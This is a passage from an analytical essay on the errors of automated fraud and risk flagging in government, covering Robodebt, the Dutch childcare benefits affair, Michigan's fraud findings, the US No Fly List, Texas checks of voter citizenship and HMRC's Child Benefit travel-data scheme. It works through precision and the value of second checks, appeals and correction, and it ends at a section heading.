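The government has refunded or cancelled the debts, and in 2022 it paid about A$112 million under a first settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. Those who chose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those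 who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about nine years after the scheme ended.

AAP News' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it had wrongly collected. It also reports that some victims went without food or died by suicide, harms that a refund cannot undo.

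### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority helps parents pay for childcare, covering up to 90% of the cost for those on low incomes. In 2013 it adopted an automated system to find fraud. Unlike Robodebt, the system estimated how risky each applicant was. According to Gilman, it associated low income and ethnic minorities with fraud, and it took into account whether an applicant had dual nationality. Gilman cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely as others to come under suspicion. A person's nationality is not evidence of what they did.

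Gilman puts the number of accused parents at up to 30,000. The size of the demands ruined many of them. The tax authority treated the benefit as all or nothing, so a family could have to repay the whole year's money because of a missing document or a small shortfall in the parents' own share. For example, a family's childcare might cost €15,000, of which the state pays €13,500 and the parents should pay €1,500. If the parents pay €300 too little, total spending is €14,700. The state's 90% share of that is €13,230, so a proportionate correction would be €270. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family owes €13,500, 50 times as much.

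A fairer model would have improved matters by spreading suspicion more evenly, but any family it flagged could still have lost €13,500 over a €300 mistake. The tax authority needed to fix the repayment rule as well as the model.

Parents could not find out why the authority suspected them or what was missing from their files, yet they had to prove their innocence. A parliamentary investigation criticised officials' distrust of parents and traced it to an assumption that 80% of the recipients were fraudsters. That assumption makes almost any flag look conclusive. If 2% of people are ineligible, as in the benefit example, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises the probability that a person is ineligible to 25%. An official who starts from 80% will put that probability at 98% after the same flag.

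The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. More than 1,600 children were taken into foster care, though that total may include some who would have been removed even if the authority had never pursued their parents. The government promised victims up to €30,000 each, but in spring 2026 Gilman described the payments as still delayed.

### What a second check can do

All three agencies could have checked their flags before acting on them. In the example of one million claimants, the classifier flags 16,000 ineligible people and 49,000 eligible ones, so its precision is about 25%. Suppose a second check confirms the flags on 90% of those ineligible people and 5% of the eligible ones. That leaves 14,400 ineligible and 2,450 eligible people flagged, and precision rises to about 85%.

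The second check works so well because its likelihood ratio multiplies the flag's. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 16, and the second check has one of 90 divided by 5, or 18. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 49 by both gives 288 to 49, or nearly 6 to 1. But the check also clears 1,600 ineligible people. The classifier had already missed 4,000, so the two steps together miss 5,600 of the 20,000 ineligible people.

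Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the classifier and the check make their mistakes independently, meaning that a wrongly flagged claimant is no more likely than any other eligible claimant to fail the check. This is often false, because whatever misled the classifier may also mislead the check. The table keeps the 90% fixed and changes only the share of wrong flags that the check confirms.

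| Share of wrong flags that the check confirms | Eligible people confirmed | Precision after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,450 | 85% |
| 20% | 9,800 | 60% |
| 50% | 24,500 | 37% |
| 90% | 44,100 | 25% |

In the last row, the agency has done 65,000 checks and its flags are no more reliable than before. An agency therefore has to measure the check's error rate on people the classifier has wrongly flagged. A rate measured on ordinary claimants can be far too low.

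Even an independent check does not justify the same action against everyone whose flag it confirms. The earlier example divided flagged people into three score bands, of whom 90%, 30% and 6% were ineligible. If the check works equally well in each band, the shares among confirmed people rise to 99%, 89% and 55%. An agency that regards a wrongful suspension as four times as bad as a missed overpayment should suspend payments only when the probability of ineligibility is at least 80%. After the check, it may suspend payments in the top two bands but not in the lowest, even though 85% of all confirmed people are ineligible.

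Making people disprove an accusation is also a second check, but usually a bad one, because it tests who keeps good records at least as much as who was overpaid. Suppose none of the 16,000 ineligible claimants can clear themselves, and 40% of the 49,000 eligible ones can't either, because they no longer have payslips from five years ago. The agency then pursues 16,000 ineligible and 19,600 eligible people, a precision of 45%. This check has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 (100% divided by 40%), compared with 18 for the check above.

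### Whether human review counts as a second check

Governments often answer worries about classifiers by promising that a person will review each flag. Human review may have helped in Michigan, where the agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings that investigators had handled and 85% of those the computer had decided. But the agency did not assign cases at random, so investigators may have received the clearer ones, and getting 44% of fraud findings wrong is still very bad.

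An interim count explains much of the failure. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff had relied on the same misleading figures as the software, so they tended to err in the same cases. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and got new information, so a phone call at the start might have prevented those accusations.

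It can also be hard to tell whether anyone really reviewed a case. According to the District Court's opinion, Michigan's staff could decide fraud cases using the same decision trees as the software. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee entered answers Pak had given two years earlier and opened a fraud investigation, which the software closed about four hours later. Another employee later testified that she saw no evidence of an automatic decision. The agency estimated that about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have come from automatic decisions, but its 2017 review classified 64% of the findings as resolved by a computer. The two figures must be based on different definitions, and an agency that wants to reassure the public can choose the lower figure.

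Experiments suggest that even skilled reviewers defer too much to automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 45%. Some of the drop could be because the images with wrong suggestions were harder. Benefit officers do a different job, but those with a long queue and less training than radiologists may well do no better.

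Agencies can reduce this deference by making reviewers think before they see the computer's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. People using these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people shown the suggestion with an explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least, so an agency that judges its software by staff satisfaction may remove the feature that protects claimants.

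The share of flags that reviewers reject does not by itself show that they are doing well. Staff in the EU's passenger screening rejected about four in five flags, so their review was clearly more than a formality. But in the benefit example, where three quarters of the flags are wrong, reviewers who rejected three quarters at random would reject the right number and still leave precision at 25%.

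A better test is to mix old cases with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work. Suppose an agency uses 60 past flags that later proved wrong, and the reviewers reject every one. By the 3/n rule, they probably confirm no more than 5% of wrong flags, which is the rate that the 85% precision depends on. The sample should include the classifier's most common mistakes, such as averaged wages. No real claimant loses anything if a reviewer gets a test case wrong.

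If reviewers fail the test, new evidence will probably help more than more warnings to be careful. However closely an investigator studies a person's average pay, they need other evidence, such as weekly figures from the employer, to discover that the average is misleading. Investigators also need enough time to contact employers, and managers who do not penalise them for clearing people.

### Flags that only select a claim for review

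In a more limited use of flags, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that picks out claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Researchers have warned that the model could still disadvantage some claimants.

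A flag that is far too unreliable to justify stopping a payment can still be a good way to choose whom to review. If the benefit agency reviewed 65,000 claimants at random, it would find about 1,300 ineligible people and trouble 49 eligible claimants for each one. By reviewing the 65,000 claimants its classifier flags, it finds 16,000 ineligible people and troubles about three eligible claimants for each.

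How much harm a flag for review can do depends on the review. The models used in Rotterdam and Amsterdam only selected people for investigation, but in Rotterdam an investigation could include a home search. A review that starts with a request for bank statements can end with a stopped payment if the claimant misses the deadline. In that case, being selected by the model has caused much of the harm, even though a member of staff stopped the payment. The department would still be asking before it stopped a payment, whereas HMRC suspended Child Benefit and asked afterwards.

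In October 2026 an MP asked the DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, what share it had upheld, and how the results differed between groups. The minister replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. The reply is consistent with the Universal Credit test, because reviewing whether a claim is correct is different from investigating fraud. But a review that finds something suspicious could presumably lead to a fraud investigation. The department should publish the same figures for the claims its model selects, along with the share that end in a suspension or a fraud referral. It should also review a random group of claims in the same way to show whether the model is any better than chance.

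The DWP has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from its work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31. To meet that target, it will be tempted to turn reviews into suspensions more quickly. It is also investing in up to 3,000 more counter-fraud staff, who could make proper checks easier to carry out.

### Matching the action to the evidence

The District Court in Michigan saw nothing inherently wrong with averaging someone's earnings to investigate an overpayment, but held that a fraud finding based on nothing else is "neither fair nor impartial". The same principle can apply to every action that follows from a flag. An agency should have evidence for each fact the action assumes, and that evidence should be stronger when a mistake would do more harm.

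An agency that sends a letter asking for documents assumes only that something might be wrong. If it demands repayment, it assumes that it overpaid a particular person by a particular amount, and if it makes a finding of fraud, it also assumes that the person acted deliberately. Suppose an agency is 85% sure that it overpaid someone, and 30% of overpaid people in similar cases acted deliberately. The probability of fraud is 0.85 × 0.3, or about 26%. A flag that is strong enough to justify stopping a payment may therefore be far too weak to justify a finding of fraud.

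| Action | Evidence the agency needs | Who has to prove what | What it may do if the person does not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the file | A flag | The agency asks nothing of the person | Nothing, since it has asked no question |
| Ask for documents | A flag likely enough to be right to justify the trouble | The agency says what looks wrong, and the person explains what they can | Try another way of reaching them |
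| Suspend future payments | A flag and an independent check that together pass the cost rule for people with similar scores | The agency shows that the person is probably ineligible | Pause payments only once it knows that the request arrived |
| Demand repayment | Records of actual income and payments for the period in question | The agency proves the overpayment and its amount | Obtain the records from employers or banks |
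| Make a fraud finding, impose a penalty or report the person to the police | Proof of the overpayment and separate evidence of intent | The agency proves both by clear and convincing evidence | Continue investigating, without counting silence as guilt |

The table treats future payments and past debts differently. People can reasonably be expected to show now and then that they still qualify for a benefit, because they know their current circumstances best. It is less reasonable to expect them to disprove an old debt, because people throw away payslips and may already have spent the money in good faith. The agency also chose when to investigate and can often compel others to produce the records.

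Dishonest claimants can ignore every letter, but they gain little from it if the agency can pause future payments and get records elsewhere. The agency will lose some cases in which the records no longer exist. Michigan's agency found it hard to get weekly wage figures from employers, and when it couldn't get them, it reversed the fraud finding. Some of those claimants had probably cheated. But a former employee has even less chance than a state agency of getting an answer from an employer.

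Cost is a weaker objection. If asking employers about each of the 433,000 people in Robodebt had cost A$100 per person, the bill would have been about A$43 million, less than 6% of the money the government collected and later had to refund.

Organised crime is the strongest objection to requiring a full second check before an agency withholds any payment. Gilman cites an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion in US unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of everything paid out. Criminal groups used stolen identities and filed claims in several states with bots. Agencies are unlikely to recover such payments, so the requirement could be very expensive. An agency may therefore be justified in holding the first payment on a new claim, based on a flag alone, while it confirms that the claimant is a real person. The hold should last a few days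 at most, and the agency should pay if it has not finished checking by then, because many claimants have just lost their only income.

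## Notice, appeal and removal from a list

A benefit agency that wrongly holds a payment for three days does limited harm. A wrong entry on a no-fly list can last for years, because the person may not know about it and has few ways to challenge it. The acceptable error rate therefore depends partly on how quickly an agency corrects its mistakes.

Suppose a security agency wrongly adds 100 people to a list every year. If it removes each of them after a month, they will spend a combined 167 years or so on the list over two decades. If it never removes anyone, the total is 20,000 years, because 2,000 people will have spent an average of ten years each on it. An agency that never corrected its mistakes would have to wrongly list fewer than one person a year to do as little harm as one that corrected them after a month.

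### How someone gets onto the No Fly List

The United States has a central terrorist watchlist and several smaller lists drawn from it, including the No Fly List. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, published in August 2025, describes most of the process:

1. An intelligence or law enforcement agency nominates a person. If the suspected link is to international terrorism, the nomination goes through the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps the classified evidence. The FBI handles purely domestic cases.
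2. The Threat Screening Center, run by the FBI, accepts or rejects the nomination. The standard is reasonable suspicion that the person is, has been or intends to be involved in terrorism. The record must also identify the person well enough for screeners to recognise a match.
3. The No Fly List has an extra test. The person must pose a threat of attacking an aircraft, the US homeland or a US government facility abroad, or of committing some other violent act of terrorism that they are capable of.
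4. When someone books a flight, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) compares their details with the lists. People on the No Fly List cannot board any flight to, from or over the United States. People on the Selectee List can fly after extra screening.

Reasonable suspicion, the standard for the no-fly list, is also what American police need to stop someone briefly in the street, and less than they need for an arrest. It has no fixed probability, but it is lower than "more likely than not", so the list can properly include people who are probably innocent. Comparing the harm done by each kind of error could justify this. If failing to stop an attacker is at least 99 times as bad as wrongly banning someone from flying, a 1% chance that a person is an attacker is enough for a ban. But a wrongful ban does more harm the longer it lasts, so an agency that lists people on weak evidence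 needs a quick way to remove them.

The watchlist has grown to more than one million people, including about 6,000 Americans. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* takes these figures from a January 2025 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. The government does not appear to publish the size of the No Fly List. According to Common Dreams (2014), leaked documents put it at over 47,000 people, including 800 Americans, in August 2013, when the whole watchlist held 680,000.

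### Shared names and wrong records

An innocent traveller can be stopped because they share a name with someone on the list, or because they are wrongly on it themselves. More identifying details can solve the first problem but not the second.

Suppose 100,000 innocent travellers have the same name as somebody on the list. A system that compares only names will flag them all. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, about 2,000 share the listed person's year of birth, and only five or six share the exact date. The real numbers would be somewhat higher, since names go in and out of fashion and screeners allow for typing errors. Airlines used to do this matching themselves, often by name alone. In 2004 Senator Edward Kennedy told a Senate hearing that airline staff had repeatedly stopped him because his name resembled an alias on a list. By the end of 2010 TSA had taken over the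 matching and was using full names, dates of birth and gender.

A traveller who is still mistaken for someone else can apply for a redress number, a seven-digit code to enter when booking. TSA puts the traveller on a Cleared List, and its system uses the number to distinguish them from the person TSA is looking for.

A redress number can't help someone whose own record is wrong, because the system has correctly matched them to that record. Someone has to review the evidence behind the listing. As GAO explains, the original information may have been false, or an innocent traveller's details may have ended up in a suspect's file. In other cases, the listing was reasonable at the time, but the person has since cut ties with a suspect.

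Agencies have been slow to find these records. In 2009 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed closed FBI terrorism investigations and found that the FBI had removed the subject from the watchlist late in 72% of those cases and not at all in 8%. In March 2025 GAO recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center review its nominations of US persons (citizens, nationals and permanent residents) every year, and that the Threat Screening Center monitor whether its own regular reviews happen on time. These were among 24 recommendations, 23 of which were still open that August.

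### Why the same people get stopped every time

Suppose a passenger has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly matched to the list on each flight. If the errors are independent, someone who takes 50 flights has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, of being stopped at least once. Among a million such travellers, about 48,800 would be stopped, nearly all only once.

Errors caused by a passenger's name or birth date are not independent across flights, because both stay the same. In the extreme case, 1,000 of the million travellers are stopped on all 50 flights and the other 999,000 are never stopped. The average risk per flight is still 0.1%, and the total is still about 50,000 stops.

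| | Errors independent | Errors always on the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers stopped at least once | 48,800 | 1,000 |
| Total stops | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Total stops if the agency corrects the record after the first | 48,800 | 1,000 |

The last row shows why correction is so valuable for a watchlist. Fixing each record after the first stop prevents 98% of the stops when the errors fall on the same people, but only about 2% when errors are random. In the random case, the agency has to improve the matching itself. Real systems are somewhere in between, but probably much closer to the right-hand column. If an agency publishes only its error rate per flight, the public can't see that a few people can hardly travel.

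### What the redress programme does

Travellers who have been delayed or refused boarding can apply to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, which the Department of Homeland Security runs through TSA. If the complaint seems to involve the watchlist, the programme sends it to the Threat Screening Center, which reviews the record with the agency that nominated the listed person. The traveller then gets a letter, which may include a redress number.

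GAO found that US persons sent in about 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023. Most had nothing to do with the watchlist, since many travellers had simply been chosen for extra screening at random. The 289 inquiries that did involve it ended like this:

| Outcome | Inquiries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the person's status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
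| Misidentified, and never on the watchlist | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive list | 9 | 3% |

Excluding 21 people who were never on the list, the government received 268 inquiries and removed 33% of the people who made them, a high rate for a list of suspected terrorists. Some people's circumstances had changed, so these listings were not necessarily all wrong from the start. But for each person it removed, the government agreed that the person no longer belonged on the list, and it might not have reviewed the listing without a complaint.

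US persons kept off a plane because of the No Fly List can also ask the government to confirm that they are on the list and, where possible, to explain why. They can then send in evidence and appeal to the head of TSA. Only nine people asked for this information during the same period. By its end, the government had moved one to a less restrictive list, and the other eight were still waiting. Redress had no overall time limits, and GAO recommended setting them.

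### Ibrahim, Latif and Fikre

In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, because she was on the No Fly List. An FBI agent had put her there by mistake. The nomination form asked him to tick the lists she should not be on, and he ticked the ones he meant her to be on. He learned of this only in 2013, when lawyers questioned him for her lawsuit. By then the government had conceded that she was not a threat to national security. In January 2014 Judge William Alsup ordered the government to find and correct the mistake in all its watchlists and related records, because agencies copy each other's entries. Better matching or a redress number would not have helped Ibrahim, because she herself was on the list.

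At that time people who complained could not find out whether they were on the list. The redress programme's letters confirmed only that officials had received and reviewed the request, according to an American Civil Liberties Union statement published by Common Dreams. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a case brought by 13 people who had been unable to fly, Judge Anna Brown ruled that this violated their right to due process, because they had no notice of the reasons and no meaningful chance to answer them. That October the government told the 13 whether they were on the list, and seven were not. The next year it introduced the procedure for confirming a person's status and giving reasons.

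Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, alleged that FBI agents told him in Sudan in 2010 that he was on the No Fly List and offered to help get him off it if he became an informant. He sued, arguing that the government had given him no fair process and had listed him because of his race, national origin and religion. The government took him off the list in 2016 and then argued that there was nothing left to decide. According to Justia's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the trial court agreed but the appeals court did not.

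The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. As Howe (2024) explains, a defendant that stops doing what it was sued for has a "formidable burden" to show that it will not start again. The government had promised not to relist Fikre based on "currently available information", but it could still relist him for similar conduct in the future. The ruling did not decide whether the original listing was lawful, but it makes it harder for an agency to avoid a judgment by removing each person who sues. Such removals would correct individual records without anyone examining how the errors arose.

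### The case for secrecy

The government's general policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is on the watchlist. Telling a suspect could reveal an informant or a method of surveillance, and the suspect might then destroy evidence or change their behaviour. The FBI instructs local police not to tell people they stop about their watchlist status.

There is a good argument for not telling suspects they are on a list when they have no idea that anyone is watching them. The argument is much weaker for someone who has just been refused boarding, because they already know that something is wrong. A terrorist group could also learn which of its members are banned from flying by having them try to board. The case for hiding the reasons for a listing is stronger, since a single detail may be enough to identify an informant.

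Courts have partly accepted the government's case for secrecy. In *Latif*, Judge Brown suggested that the government could provide unclassified summaries or show the evidence to a lawyer with security clearance. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), an appeals court rejected the due process claims of four of the original plaintiffs who were still on the list, even though the government had withheld some of its reasons. In Fikre's case, the government warned that allowing such lawsuits could force it to disclose classified information. The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case* reports that the Supreme Court rejected this argument. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that he did not read the decision as requiring such disclosure as a matter of course.

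A summary of the evidence can leave out details that a person needs to challenge it. If an informant has lied about a meeting, the accused person may need the date to prove they were elsewhere. An agency that cannot reveal its reasons loses one of the best ways to find its own mistakes, so it should require stronger evidence before listing anyone and have someone outside the nominating agency recheck the record.

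### Why successful appeals understate errors

The number of successful appeals understates how many people a system wrongly flags, because it includes only those who learn about the flag, appeal and win. Agencies sometimes cite a low number as evidence that they rarely make mistakes. Suppose a system wrongly flags 1,000 people. If 30% of them find out, 20% of those appeal and 70% of the appeals succeed, the agency will count 42 errors. A more confusing appeal form could halve that count without reducing the number of people wrongly flagged.

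People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so a 70% success rate on appeal does not show that 70% of all flags are wrong.

The watchlist figures leave a wide range for the number of Americans wrongly listed. The 88 removals are about 1.5% of the roughly 6,000 Americans on the list. If all of them had applied and the government had removed 33%, as it did among those who actually applied, there would have been about 2,000 removals. These figures are approximate because the removals and the count of 6,000 come from different years. Most Americans on the watchlist are not on the No Fly List and may never have noticed a reason to complain. Michigan's reversal of 70% of its unappealed fraud findings is a clearer example of errors that went unappealed.

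An agency can get a much better estimate by reviewing a random sample of its list. If reviewers who had no part in the nominations checked 300 of the 6,000 records, they could estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share that should be removed. They could do this without notifying the people on the list.

### Checking the citizenship of voters

US states have recently run a similar check on registered voters, who do get notice. In 2025 the federal government gave states free access to SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system for checking immigration status and citizenship. That October, the Texas Secretary of State announced that the office had run more than 18 million voters through SAVE and found 2,724 "potential noncitizens". The office sent their names to the counties to investigate. Under Texas law, a county can write to such a voter to ask for proof of citizenship,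 and can cancel the registration if the voter does not provide it within 30 days.

The state could have checked more before involving the voters. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that hundreds of them had registered through the Department of Public Safety, which requires proof of citizenship and keeps copies. The Secretary of State's office had not looked at those records. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the office was checking them by May 2026, about seven months after it sent out the names, and the state then told counties to reinstate some of the voters immediately.

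The Secretary of State released results in September 2026. Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026) quotes them, along with a journalist's count of the cases referred for possible prosecution.

| Result | Voters | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to be citizens | 578 | 21% |
| Referred to the state attorney general | 117 | 4% |
| Neither | 2,029 | 74% |

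The 21% that the journalist called an error rate is only the minimum share of flags that were wrong. If everyone in the last row is also a citizen, the share is 96%. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) reports that a citizenship audit in Utah found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely ones among more than 2 million voter records. As a rough estimate, the same rate in Texas would give about 470, so at most 17% of its flags would be right. Texas has a larger share of immigrants than Utah, so the real figure could be much higher.

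Texas has previously counted people who did not answer a letter as noncitizens. The Texas Tribune reports that Governor Greg Abbott announced the state had removed 6,500 noncitizens from the voter rolls, when it had removed only 581 people for that reason and the rest for not replying. As with Robodebt, people had to disprove the government's suspicion, although proving citizenship is usually easier than finding old payslips.

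The results elsewhere seem similar. *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) reports that a study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found that 22% of the people SAVE flagged were citizens. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that the study still describes SAVE as a valuable initial screen. That seems right, because SAVE reduced 18 million Texas voters to a list that officials could check by hand, and the 578 known mistakes are only about one in 31,000 voters. But *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program* (Singh, 2026) rightly warns that misusing SAVE could stop citizens from voting.

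Better data can prevent many of these mistakes. Of the 578 Texans who turned out to be citizens, 506 were cleared because the federal government had added passport records to SAVE after the state's initial search. If the state had waited for those records or searched its own, hundreds of citizens could have avoided suspicion.

Reinstating a voter also does not undo the harm if an election has already passed. Texas is known to have been checking its own records in May 2026, but it held primary elections in March, so a citizen removed over the winter could have lost the chance to vote. Counties should leave a registration active until they have checked the available records.

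## Moving from pilot to full scale and knowing when to stop

A pilot measures the error rate of one system. If an agency then changes the data, the checks or the staff, that rate may no longer apply, even if everyone still thinks of the system as the same one. This happened with HMRC's search for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad, according to the National Audit Office's investigation of June 2026.

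### The 2024 pilot

With some exceptions, parents must live in the UK to claim Child Benefit. After parents first claim for a baby, HMRC may have no contact with the family until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a parent leaves the country.

For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. Airline data suggested that 4,262 of them had been out of the UK for 12 weeks or more. HMRC dropped 79 of these for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died. Experienced staff then looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax. If a claimant evidently still had a job in the UK, HMRC closed the case without contacting them. This payroll check removed 527 people, or 12% of the original matches.

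HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended their payments immediately and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and took this as support for suspending payments before asking questions.

But the pilot also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families, 39% of those suspended. Under the cost rule, suspending people with a 61% chance of being ineligible treats a wrongful suspension as at most 1.6 times as bad as a missed overpayment. HMRC planned to find about 75,000 ineligible claims over five years. At the pilot's rates, it would also have suspended payments to about 47,000 eligible families. Its equality assessment said that eligible people affected by the scheme would be less than 1% of recipients and would face a "small additional administrational burden". The percentage was right,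 since 47,000 is about 0.7% of 6.9 million families, but losing a payment is more than an administrative burden.

### What changed before the rollout

HMRC had planned to run the full scheme with staff experienced in tax credit investigations, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The payroll check requires judgement, because a gap in someone's pay or a job as a company director can make the records misleading. HMRC thought the check was too difficult for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension.

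HMRC could have used its pilot to estimate the effect of removing the early check. Without the check, it would have suspended all 4,183 people it investigated. If the 527 with UK jobs were all eligible, wrongful suspensions would have risen by 37%, from 1,411 to 1,938.

HMRC also wrote a longer letter, with 73 questions over 14 pages, for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which includes the EU. HMRC did not test this letter before sending it, and believes it went to most of the claimants.

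The other change was unplanned. The Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of the pilot's 12 months, and HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun. The share of claimants matched had stayed about the same, so the change did not show in the totals. But the longer period made HMRC more likely to suspend a parent's payments because of time spent abroad before the child was born. Checking the dates on a few dozen matches would probably have revealed the change.

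The rollout began in August 2025 with 200 to 400 enquiries a week. By late October HMRC was opening over 5,000 a week and had suspended payments in 23,794 cases.

### Journeys missing from the data

Airline data record plans to travel, and people who flew out of Northern Ireland but came home through Ireland looked as if they had never returned. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that the Home Office has no access to data from Dublin Airport. Driving across the border leaves no travel record either, because the UK and Ireland share a Common Travel Area in which British and Irish citizens can move freely. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 (90%) of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants in the rollout were eligible.

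People elsewhere had similar problems if they flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, because HMRC used only flight data. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* describes two others who never left, a mother whose child had a seizure at the departure gate and a woman without a passport who HMRC believed had moved to Spain.

HMRC knew that travel data could not prove where someone lived, so it included the payroll check in the pilot. It could also have looked at the pilot results by region. If Northern Ireland made up the same share of matches in the pilot as in the rollout, the pilot had about 145 cases from there, probably enough to reveal an unusually high error rate.

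### Why the published error shares differ

Published figures for the share of people wrongly caught up in the scheme range from 46% to 71%. The 71% figure comes from PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026).

| Share | Date | People counted as eligible | Out of | Cases still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | Pilot, final result | 1,938, including 527 whose payments never stopped | 4,183 matches investigated | 0 |
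| 63% | 30 November 2025 | 14,994 | 23,794 suspensions | 7,781 |
| 71% | End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 23,794 suspensions | about 5,600 |
| 59% | April 2026 | 14,156 | 23,794 suspensions | 628 |

The November and December shares should have been minimums, since more of the open cases could turn out to be eligible. Instead, the share fell because HMRC had mistakenly included cases that it had assessed but never opened, as Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains. On the corrected figures that Marks later published, the shares were about 45% at the end of November and 54% at the end of December.

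The pilot's 46% and the rollout's 59% are shares of the matches HMRC investigated, and the corresponding shares found ineligible are 54% and 38%. Counting only people whose payments stopped gives a better comparison of the harm to families. By that measure, 39% of suspensions were wrong in the pilot and about 61% in the rollout, using the July 2026 figures for closed cases. The National Audit Office's widely quoted figure of over 8,000 eligible claimants apparently leaves out 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after a late payroll check. In total, HMRC wrongly suspended payments to about 14,400 people.

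Moving the payroll check explains only part of the increase. Even without those 5,327 people, about 49% of the decided cases in the rollout were wrongful suspensions. HMRC says the rate was higher than in the pilot because, once problems emerged, it let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. This may have let some ineligible people keep their payments. But HMRC also ended the claims of people who did not reply, so some of those it counted as ineligible may have been eligible. The woman supposedly living in Spain, for example, ignored her letter because she thought it was a scam.

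### Savings and compensation

HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. The estimated saving is about £6,300 per ineligible claim, or nearly three years of payments for a family with two children, so it seems to depend on how long HMRC thinks people would have kept claiming.

Before the rollout, HMRC had forecast a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, based on savings of £389 million and costs of £28 million over five years. A small part of this came from other Child Benefit checks. The government usually expects at least £3 for every £1. A minimum return is a poor way to decide when to stop such a scheme, because savings could fall by more than three quarters and still meet it, and the calculation includes no cost for families whose payments are wrongly suspended.

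By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each. It cited the low level of compensation and complaints as evidence about claimants' experience. But it compensated only people who could show financial loss or distress, and fewer than one in 250 of those wrongly suspended received compensation. It also handled over 22,500 calls about the rollout, and could not tell the auditors the average time eligible families had waited for their money.

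### A decision without an owner

HMRC moved the payroll check and lengthened the letter after a workshop in May 2025, where operations staff, analysts and policy staff felt empowered to make these decisions themselves. HMRC's internal auditors later found that no senior official was responsible for the scheme, and that no committee had to approve the move from pilot to rollout. Nobody had assessed the risk of the changes or considered how much risk HMRC was willing to accept.

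A cross-government board approved the wider use of the travel data in July 2025. HMRC had already decided to change the process by then, but it did not tell the board, and the rules did not require it to. The board has since introduced an annual check on whether agencies have changed their methods. This is an improvement, but an annual check could still come too late, because HMRC opened all 23,794 cases in about three months.

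HMRC monitored the rollout. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a minister's answer to Parliament, says that HMRC had ways of sharing weekly management information and staff feedback. But it apparently had no set threshold at which it had to act. In the week of 29 September, calls from claimants rose from 8% to 13% of active enquiries. HMRC recognised the problem around mid-October and stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month, after opening over 14,000 since 6 October. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise, perhaps because only about 0.3% of claimants were affected.

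### The auditors' view and the second rollout

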